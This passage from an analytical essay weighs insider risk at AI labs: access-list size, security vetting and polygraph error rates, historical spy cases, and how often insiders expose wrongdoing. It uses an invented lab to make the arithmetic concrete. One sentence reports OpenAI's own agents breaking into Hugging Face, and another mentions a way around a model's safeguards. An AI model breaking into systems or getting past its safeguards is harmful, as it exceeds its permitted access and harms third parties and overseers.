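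OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. The tents described earlier presumably cover some of this work. Staff had been complaining about the company's security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some took their concerns to its leaders and its board. These employees were inside observers reporting that too many people could see too much, which would have been harder to notice from inside a tent.

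### The data that would settle it

To find out whether longer access lists cause more theft, a lab would need records that few organisations keep. For each list, it would need the number of people on it each month, what each person could do with the asset, and every theft, attempt and near miss. It would also need to record when each insider's theft began, so that someone like Walker is counted against the list from the year he began spying. Without these records, nobody can separate the effect of numbers from that of privilege or monitoring, because a company that shortens a list usually tightens its monitoring in the same month.

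If OpenAI introduced its tents team by team, it could have a rare chance to compare stolen logins, suspicious downloads and security complaints in teams already using tents with those in teams still waiting. Giving some teams the monitoring without the tent would make it easier to separate the effects of the two.

Successful thefts are too rare for one company's record to show whether theft rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose Marram's 60 engineers with access to the weights have gone five years without a theft. Those 300 person-years rule out only yearly rates above about 1% per person, which is ten times the illustrative *p* and ten thousand times the rate suggested by the count of American spies. To rule out rates above 0.1%, Marram would need about 3,000 person-years without a theft, and it would also have to be sure that no theft had gone undetected.

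Several labs could pool their records. Bunn and Sagan noted in 2014 that nuclear operators routinely shared safety incidents through international bodies but had no comparable system for security incidents. AI labs have reason to be reluctant, since each incident reveals a weakness to competitors and regulators, and perhaps to attackers. They could report each incident, along with the number of people who had access, to an outside body that published only totals.

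The tests Bunn suggests might produce answers sooner. Marram could hire outsiders to pose as recruiters, investors or colleagues who have lost their passwords, and to approach people on access lists of different lengths. It would then measure what share of people gave something away and what share reported the approach. If the share of people deceived was the same on long and short lists, total risk would grow with length, as the formula predicts. If people on short lists reported far more approaches, the case for small teams would be stronger than the formula implies. If the recruiters did better with short lists, perhaps because they could study each target for longer, that case would be much weaker.

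Such tests measure carelessness much better than betrayal. A lab could in principle offer its own engineers fake bribes, but that would probably damage the trust that makes people report real ones, and an engineer who suspected a test would respond correctly.

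## How far vetting and clearances reduce the risk

Vetting is the usual way to lower *p*, the chance that any one person with access turns against the lab. With good enough vetting, a lab could keep hundreds of people informed and still be fairly safe from insiders. The American government has vetted people for access to secrets since the Second World War, and its record is the best available guide to how well vetting would work for a lab.

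### How a clearance is decided

An applicant for an American security clearance needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor with classified work. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

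Since 2017, adjudicators across the government have used the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance, foreign ties, money, crime, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, outside activities, and the handling of secrets and computers. Adjudicators judge the whole person rather than adding up points. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the system deliberately turns away some loyal people to avoid admitting a disloyal one.

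Foreign relatives do not automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers which country they live in, whether that country tries to get secrets from Americans, and whether the applicant might have to choose between the relatives and the United States. Under the guidelines, adjudicators also may not discriminate by national origin, hold counselling alone against someone, or deny a clearance solely because of a polygraph examiner's reading of the charts.

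The guidelines state that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence. An investigation can find debts, lies and suspicious contacts, but it can't predict a later change of loyalty. To address this, the government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run for as long as a person holds the clearance. Related directives in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* cover polygraphs, what holders must report about themselves, and searches of their public social media.

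### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Spies are rare, and a test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. The best-known demonstration came out of a dispute over the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while someone answers questions. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had a polygraph programme that covered about 800 employees. Congress extended it to 13,000 in 1999 and to about 20,000 a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Some weapons scientists kept objecting, and in 2001 Congress asked for a scientific review.

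The National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means roughly that if an examiner tested one spy and one loyal employee, the spy would look more deceptive nine times in ten. The Council thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the employee fails.

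| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,245 |

The last two columns are calculated from the Council's figures. If a share *b* of employees are spies, and a share *s* of the spies and a share *f* of everyone else fail the test, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). On the sensitive setting, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so someone who fails is about five times as likely to be a spy as the average employee. Since the average employee's chance is only 1 in 1,000, the person is still almost certainly loyal. If the share of spies were 1 in 100,000, someone who failed would have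 about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being one.

On the sensitive setting, the test still reduces the risk usefully, since people who pass are about a quarter as likely to be spies as employees in general. But 16% of loyal staff fail. If Marram, the invented lab, tested the 60 engineers who can copy its weights and removed everyone who failed, it would lose about ten loyal engineers and have roughly a 5% chance of removing a spy. If it also tested its 300 inside observers, it would lose about 48 loyal observers.

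Combining checks helps if they make different mistakes. If Marram's security team added a second test that was equally accurate and entirely independent, and flagged only people who failed both, it would catch about six of the ten spies in the Council's population of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 256 loyal employees. But the checks in a background investigation are not independent. An applicant with family in China may look risky on the foreign-contacts form, the travel record and the polygraph because of the same relatives. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods, but found no serious studies of doing so.

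The National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most lead to a closer investigation. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests too, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate one, and no such test exists for disloyalty. Software that flags unusual behaviour at a lab has the same problem, although a flag may point to a specific file transfer that somebody can check.

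### Cleared people who spied, leaked or attacked

Seven famous cases show what vetting can miss, though not how often it does, because they include only people who got through.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, was already passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union when he joined the Manhattan Project in 1943. The Americans relied on British assurances about him. Ana Montes agreed to help Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, hired her in 1985, and she became its leading analyst on Cuba. She acted from political conviction, so there was no unexplained wealth to find. *Stamp out polygraphs*, a polemic on a personal website, argues that she was able to continue partly because of misplaced trust in a polygraph she had passed. In 1996 a colleague told a security officer that he suspected she was under Cuban influence.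 The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he dropped the matter until the FBI began looking for a Cuban agent several years later.

Better vetting might have caught Fuchs and Montes before they gained access to secrets. It would probably not have caught Theodore Hall, a physicist the Manhattan Project hired at 18. He offered its secrets to the Soviets several months later because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. An 18-year-old has very little past to investigate, and some of the researchers AI labs most want to hire are not much older.

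Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen had worked for their agencies for years or decades, and the warning signs appeared while they were spying. Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards* reports that he passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 and explained his lavish spending by saying that his wife's family was rich, which apparently nobody checked for some time. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general, relayed by Deseret News, criticised the polygraph office for passing him despite signs that he had lied about money. The Los Angeles Times' editorial on the Senate's inquiry, *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994), adds that he was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports.

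Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying three years after he joined and continued intermittently for more than 21 years, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). The FBI never gave him a polygraph in his 25-year career and reinvestigated him once. In that 1996 check, he did not have to file a detailed financial statement, and the main investigators didn't see his personnel file or credit report, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. He kept Soviet cash in a savings account at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The inspector general found that coworkers and supervisors knew of many of his security breaches, but the FBI documented only one.

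He also knew how the FBI's security worked. Bunn and Sagan write that he searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph. They recommend especially strong monitoring of people who know how an organisation protects itself. At a lab, this would include the security team and probably the inspectors Marram wants for its compartments.

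Edward Snowden worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2013 he gave journalists a large number of secret surveillance documents. He later said he had taken his last contracting job to gather evidence. The NSA responded partly by planning to automate most of its system administrators' work. Nobody has shown that a foreign government was paying him when he took the documents. Vetting meant to keep out potential leakers would also be meant to keep out people like him, who believe they have seen wrongdoing.

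The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, for the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected at least 22 people and killed five. Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion as the best available. In their account, he probably did not intend to kill anyone, but wanted to revive interest in anthrax, which would also have helped his vaccine work and his standing with colleagues. Checks for loyalty or terrorist connections would not have found this motive. An AI lab should consider similar cases, perhaps a safety researcher who stages a dangerous incident to make her managers take the risk seriously.

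Drawing on cases like these, Bunn and Sagan warn that background checks often miss existing problems, and that a person who passed honestly may change or come under threat later. They also warn that organisations which see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to assume that insider threats happen elsewhere. Clearances don't make people careful. John Deutch handled highly sensitive files on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA.

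### Cases that vetting prevented

Successful vetting leaves little public evidence. The clearest case may be Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to join the CIA. He lied about these contacts during the hiring process. In 2010 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to China, and he later received a four-year prison sentence. Public accounts do not make clear whether the screening exposed him or investigators already knew about the contacts.

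The number of refused clearances does not show how much vetting reduces the risk. Adjudicators have to refuse doubtful cases, so most people they turn away for debts or foreign ties would probably never have betrayed anyone. The low number of known American spies is also weak evidence. Vetting may explain it, but spying might simply be rare, and nobody has a comparable group of unvetted people with the same access.

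Deterrence is probably the larger benefit. The National Research Council thought polygraph programmes likely discourage violations, deter bad applicants and prompt some people to confess. These effects depend on people believing that the machine works, so an honest account of its accuracy weakens them. Managers who trust it too much may also relax other precautions, which the Council considered a danger.

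The benefits of vetting would differ by role. A short background check that catches a forged employment history or an undisclosed second employer is cheap, and a lab would want to repeat it after hiring because employees can take second jobs later, as Linwei Ding allegedly did. The case for very intrusive vetting depends mainly on the assumption that it deters professional spies, who have the most practice at passing it.

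### The cost in people

An American clearance normally requires American citizenship, so a lab that admitted only cleared staff to its most important work would lose many of its researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fewer than 70% would be ineligible, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and may include Americans who studied abroad. The share would still be large enough for ISL5's rule about staff cleared by a single country to severely reduce the pool of researchers a lab could use.

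On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer.

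The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the flaws found this way were minor and could be found with other public models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders had little to check its account against while the government stayed silent. A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, though not Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

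Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, though nobody had assessed them individually. The ban treated an engineer from Canada the same as one with close ties to a Chinese defence company, while an American with large gambling debts kept access. SEAD-4 would have distinguished between these three people far better. The ban also weakened internal oversight, because staff who cannot use a model cannot notice it behaving strangely. How much safety work Anthropic lost is not public.

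Just Security proposes vetting that grows stricter with access. Most employees would need simple checks. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign travel, business and contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face vetting close to SEAD-4. The proposal draws on a rule for arms exporters under which employees are assessed by their contacts rather than nationality alone. This would spare most foreign researchers from exclusion, but Chinese nationals, who make up a large part of the field, might still have to stay out of tests designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model. Those tests are among the work that most needs observers.

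This kind of vetting is also hard for a private company in California. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, state law generally requires it to explain the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this could stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a spy would learn what they had found.

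The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which suggested government help with vetting, could ease the problem. It came out about a week before the Commerce letter and gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with companies, a period that ended in early October. The published text doesn't promise clearances, set criteria, or specify who would have to be vetted or what would happen to someone who failed.

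Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and only recommend whether the lab should grant access. This would protect sources, but an employee might lose the most important part of her job without learning why, and her managers could not judge whether the recommendation was sound. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers. The government could then be both a lab's customer and the judge of which employees may see the work it is buying, which would give anyone worried about military misuse of a model reason for concern.

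### Do vetted people think alike?

Vetting seems more likely to narrow the range of backgrounds in a lab than the range of opinions, although the two are related. Critics of small teams suspect that it leaves a lab with people who judge alike and stay silent. Agreement with managers is not a criterion in SEAD-4, but vetting may still narrow a group indirectly, because people with foreign families, unusual lives or a strong dislike of surveillance may refuse to apply. The National Research Council warned that polygraph programmes could drive away skilled staff who feared a false result. It also reported evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the reactions examiners expect of liars.

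People cleared for highly secret work have sometimes openly opposed their leaders. In July 1945, seventy scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan until the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had been given a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima, so their willingness to object did little good without a working channel. The weapons scientists who fought the Energy Department's polygraphs more than fifty years later had more success, since their opposition helped bring about the scientific review. But they were defending their own working conditions, which is easier than reporting a superior.

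In other cases, vetted people stayed silent, though not because they all thought alike. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had earlier worked at five American nuclear plants with unescorted access. He talked to fellow union members about a coming holy war, and apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to. Army officers saw Nidal Hasan defend suicide bombers for years before the Fort Hood shooting. Bunn and Sagan attribute the officers' silence to the tedious removal procedure, the shortage of officers, Hasan's upcoming transfer, and some officers' fear of seeming to discriminate against a Muslim.

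Fear of losing a clearance may matter more than similarity among cleared staff. Someone whose career depends on holding a clearance has a strong reason not to become known as difficult, whatever she privately thinks. A lab can address similarity by recruiting more widely, but to address fear it needs to stop managers from using access as a punishment, perhaps by requiring someone outside their control to approve every suspension.

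A lab could find out which effect is stronger, because objections are much more common than thefts. Suppose Marram introduced strict vetting for 600 employees, starting with 300 chosen at random. Before and after vetting those 300, it could show all 600 a realistic test report with a planted flaw, such as a quietly raised limit, and record who objected. If 30% of the unvetted group objected and only 20% of the vetted group did, a sample of that size would usually be large enough to detect the difference. If the people who left or failed the vetting had been the most likely to object beforehand, selection would explain the gap. If the same people objected less after they had passed, the likelier cause would be the vetting itself or the fear of losing what it gave them.

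## Does wrongdoing come out sooner when more insiders know?

The formula for leaks also gives the chance that someone will report wrongdoing. If *m* observers could recognise it and each independently reports it with chance *q*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With an illustrative *q* of 2%, the chance is 10% for 5 observers, 33% for 20 and over 99.9% for 500.

The first report also tends to come sooner when there are more observers. If each observer has a 2% chance per year of reporting, the first report arrives after an average of ten years with 5 observers, two and a half years with 20, and five weeks with 500. When Marram stopped sending test reports outside its testing team, the number of observers fell from 300 to 40, which would lengthen the average wait from two months to 15. A manager who wants to hide a failed test until after a release may need to keep it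 secret for only three months.

These figures assume that each person decides alone and that the 2% stays the same however many people know. But colleagues talk to each other, and they may behave differently when they know others have seen the same thing.

### When everyone waits for someone else

Observers at one company have the same managers and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained, so if one is afraid to report, the others probably are too. Suppose that nobody dares to report at half of all companies, and that each observer at the other half has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is 2%, but the chance of a report at a randomly chosen company can never exceed 50%, however many observers it has, because extra observers at a frightened company won't report either. A frightened company would gain more from one inspector whom only the board can dismiss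 than from another 200 observers.

People may also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak, as Sagan's guards did when they slackened in a larger force. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each observer gains *b* if anyone reports the wrongdoing, and anyone who reports loses a smaller amount *c*. If they all reason alike, they settle on a chance of reporting that leaves each of them equally well off whether she reports or not. This happens when the chance that everybody else stays silent equals *c*/*b*. The chance that all *m* observers stay silent is then (*c*/*b*)^(*m*/(*m*−1)), which rises as the group grows.

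| Assumption | 5 observers | 20 observers | 500 observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reports independently, with a chance of 2% | 10% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| Half of companies silence everyone, and elsewhere the chance is 4% | 9% | 28% | 50% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, with reporting costing half of what each person gains | 58% | 52% | 50% |

The last row starts high only because of the cost chosen for the example. The important result is that it falls as the group grows. Each person's chance of reporting drops from 16% in a group of 5 to 3.6% in a group of 20 and 0.14% in a group of 500, so the extra people don't make a report more likely.

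Milder shirking would not cancel out the benefit of having more observers. If 20 observers each have a 2% chance of reporting, a group of 500 is less likely to produce a report only if each person's chance falls below 0.08%, a twenty-fifth as high. The dilemma also leaves out people who would report on principle, whatever they expected their colleagues to do. If one employee in 100 is like that, a group of 500 almost certainly includes at least one (99.3%), while a group of 20 has an 18% chance. This is probably the best reason to want many observers, since a lab can't easily tell in advance which employees would report on principle.

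### How long do secrets last?

The best-known attempt to measure how the number of insiders affects exposure comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, examined whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He assumed that each participant has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. With *N* participants, the expected number of exposures a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

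To estimate *p*, Grimes used three real secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. They were PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which the American public health service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

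| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, to favor the conspirators, and concluded that secrets among 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. His numbers hardly support "quickly", since with a *p* of 4 in a million, 1,000 people have only about a 4% chance of exposing a secret within ten years. The model does make his largest examples very unlikely to stay secret, since he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as part of a moon hoax.

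The first version also had an error in its curves for secrets whose participants die or leave. These curves rose and then fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In one example, the chance of exposure peaked at 38% after 29 years. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *t*φ with a sum over time that allows for a changing number of participants, so the curves now only rise. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

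Because φ can't exceed 1, the model also never gives a secret more than a 63% chance of coming out in its first year, even if a million people know it and each is very likely to talk. Grimes kept the same expression in his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The limit makes little difference when *p* is tiny, but the model would understate how fast a talkative staff exposes a secret.

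For Marram's 300 observers over five years, the model gives a 0.6% chance of exposure with the lowest *p* and about 30% with the highest. With 15 observers, even the highest gives under 2%. These figures are much worse for oversight than those from the illustrative 2%, and they vary fiftyfold depending on which scandal is used to estimate *p*.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes chose only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out. If the NSA had run ten programmes like PRISM, each known to 30,000 people for six years, and only one had leaked, there would have been one leak in 1.8 million person-years. That would make *p* about a seventh of Grimes's lowest figure.

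Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as participants. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, *p* would be a hundred times higher than Grimes estimated. This flaw makes people look more discreet than they are. The other flaw has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

The philosopher Dentith, whom Hagen cites, points out that none of the three people who exposed Grimes's secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. They had come across it through their work. Participants have their own guilt to hide, so a lab that restricts a project to the people who carry it out may lose those who would have objected.

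One disclosure is often not enough. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972, and a group that included another health service employee sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers without result. Hagen argues more broadly that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence, and some of his examples, such as supposed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, are weak. But the objection to Grimes's sample doesn't depend on them.

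### Who catches fraud

Corporate fraud provides much larger samples. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

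This is good evidence that employees help expose fraud, but poor evidence that fraud will come out if enough of them know about it. Somebody inside each company presumably knew, yet an outsider seems to have exposed the fraud first in five cases out of six. Even at Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the outsiders, so employees' true share is probably higher than 17%.

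Financial rewards made a large difference. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that this gap remained after they accounted for other differences between industries.

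A lab that must keep a team small could therefore try to raise *q*. In the formula, 20 observers who each have a 6% chance of reporting do as well as 60 who each have a 2% chance. But reporting often harmed employees even in this sample, where they had chosen to do it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost much of their role. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name, which would be hard to do in a team of 12.

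The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered.

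The 2026 figures show no steady pattern between an organisation's size and its loss per fraud case, though larger organisations might be expected to lose less if a larger staff brought fraud to light sooner.

| Employees | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 22% | $126,000 |
| 100 to 999 | 23% | $110,000 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 29% | $100,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 26% | $123,000 |

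Total staff is a poor guide to the number of observers, as Marram's sales hiring showed. Six people may handle a false invoice whether the company employs 60 people or 20,000. Large organisations also handle more money, so a fraud there can grow faster before anyone sees it.

The association's 2018 *Report to the Nations* comes closer to a test. Tips uncovered 29% of frauds at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 44% at larger ones. But organisations with a hotline found 46% of their frauds through tips, against 30% for those without, and small organisations rarely have one. In 2026, 24% of small organisations had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. Hotlines could account for the whole difference in tips. So could people's reluctance to report the person who pays them, since owners or executives committed 29% of the frauds at small organisations and only 16% at larger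 ones.

ACFE also says employees trained to recognise fraud are more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of employees who gave tips had such training. But 67% of the organisations in the study offered it, so trained employees were only slightly over-represented among them.

The association's cases are least comparable to AI labs in the situation that matters most, when a lab's leaders break a safety promise. In most of the association's cases the employer is the victim, and managers are usually glad to get a tip. At a lab, the people who would receive the tip may be the ones who broke the promise. The frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study are closer to that situation, because managers committed them in the company's name.

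### The surveillance programme after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. The White House told very few people about the programme, including very few lawyers. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported in an unclassified review that, for well over a year, the Justice Department had relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, to assess the programme's legality. His immediate superior, who would normally have reviewed his opinions, did not know the programme existed. The inspectors general criticised this arrangement and found that Yoo had misdescribed parts of what the NSA was doing in his analysis.

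An effective objection came after Yoo left in 2003 and other lawyers gained access to the programme. They concluded that his reasoning did not support all of it. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme, but the president renewed it anyway. He agreed to changes after several senior officials prepared to resign, though the lawyers did not tell the public. A few more lawyers, with the skill to judge the programme and the standing to refuse, achieved more than the much larger number of technical staff who had been running it since 2001.

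The New York Times revealed the programme to the public in December 2005, more than four years after it began. One of the newspaper's sources, by his own later account, was a Justice Department lawyer who had never been admitted to the programme but had noticed that some surveillance requests followed an unusual route. The newspaper had held the story for about a year, so part of the delay came after the press already knew.

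Hagen describes others who spoke out. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, went to Congress, then to a reporter when the official channels failed, and was prosecuted. Hagen thinks they had little effect because they could not prove enough, whereas Snowden brought documents. He overstates this, since the 2005 article set off years of public argument and Congress changed the surveillance law in 2008. Still, a well-run compartment is best at keeping in documents like those Snowden brought.

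The case is clearer evidence for adding a few qualified people to a secret project than for adding hundreds. It doesn't show how much sooner the public would have known if the White House had told 50 more lawyers, because the lawyers it did tell kept the secret.

### What staff at AI labs reported

In some AI cases, observers were trying to improve security. According to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, the OpenAI staff who had been complaining about security since at least 2022 thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. They worried about the shared code store and about research documents on Slack and GitHub. Employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing new models, and did not always check the changes for security flaws.

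To see the problem, these employees needed to know only who had access to what, not any training recipe. A lab that divides its research into compartments could still show all its staff the access rules, and a researcher who found she could open another team's files could then report it.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following year, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after the hack of the company's Slack, so his warning reached the people with the most power to act on it. Some employees still came away from meetings with leaders thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

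OpenAI did make changes. It hired a new security chief in October 2024, had tents in place by July 2025, and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive now in charge of securing its internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This was nearly four years after the earliest warnings and weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face and Hacktron's researchers had broken into OpenAI. The company announced plans for more security work when Reuters asked for comment.

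OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The warnings may well have shaped some of the earlier changes, since companies rarely explain publicly why they tighten a rule. But the reporting is consistent with OpenAI having moved fastest after embarrassing incidents. Delay also became riskier. The disorder of the shared code store may once have deterred intruders, but they can now use AI agents to search it.

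The disclosure formula gives only the chance of a first report, which at OpenAI came early. If managers have a one in ten chance of acting on any report, the chance that somebody reports and managers act is 1 − (1 − 0.1*q*)^*m*. With a *q* of 2%, it is about 1% for 5 observers, 4% for 20 and 63% for 500. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that managers judge each report independently, which is not the case when all the reports reach the same executives.

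The second case is a report that Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI, wrote for the State Department. Gladstone's founders spoke with more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), some employees privately described a lax approach to safety, or doubted that their lab could contain the systems it expected to build. Many technical staff thought their lab's security would not withstand a sustained attempt by a skilled attacker to steal its technology.

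Gladstone's chief executive said many of these people feared that speaking publicly would lose them their influence over later decisions. This fear differs from fear of dismissal, and it could weaken small teams in particular, since the person closest to the most important project has the most influence to lose. People who would not go to a newspaper did talk to researchers who promised not to name them or their employer, which suggests that *q* depends heavily on who is asking.

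Gladstone also heard about mistakes inside security teams. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) relayed an insider's account of a lab security official who was unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. A spy agency would be unlikely to publish a model it had stolen, and the insider evidently saw this flaw in the official's reasoning. Gladstone's founders also described staff taking laptops to coffee shops and running experiments on models without proper supervision.

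The evidence is thin. Gladstone did not identify the labs, so no one could check the claims against any particular company's practices, and people with worries were probably more willing to talk than others. The firm also argued for strong government action, which gave it a reason to stress the alarming accounts. The State Department said the report did not explicitly represent the government's views, and Google DeepMind said it took security seriously. Even so, the complaints about security resemble those that OpenAI employees later described to Reuters.

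### Evidence that would settle the question

Government archives could provide the sample that Grimes lacked. Agencies keep lists of who has access to secret compartments, and they declassify many old programmes on a schedule, whether or not anything leaked. A historian could take a random sample of programmes from the same decade and record how many people knew about each, whether it involved serious wrongdoing, and when any report reached a superior, a legislator or the press. Selecting programmes by age would remove much of the bias towards exposed secrets, but not all, because agencies may keep the worst programmes secret for longer. If wrongdoing came out only slightly sooner in programmes with 500 people than in programmes with 50, the case for many observers would depend mostly on the errors they catch internally.

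A lab could test shirking directly. Marram could send 400 employees a test report with a planted error, telling half of them that five people had received it and the other half that 50 had. If 20% of those told five and 10% of those told 50 reported the error, people would be leaving it to others, but a group of 50 would still have a 99% chance of catching it, against 67% for a group of five. The larger group would do worse only if its reporting rate fell to about 2%. The test would measure willingness to point out a mistake, which takes far less courage than accusing a chief executive.

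The easiest evidence to gather is already in the labs' own files. For each safety or security concern since 2022, a lab could record how many people knew about the problem, how many raised it and when, and when somebody fixed it. Labs could pool these records, as they could pool their records of thefts. OpenAI's record would show whether the years of warnings came from five persistent people or from hundreds, and whether complaints backed by many people got a faster response.

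## Leak investigations and confidentiality agreements at AI companies

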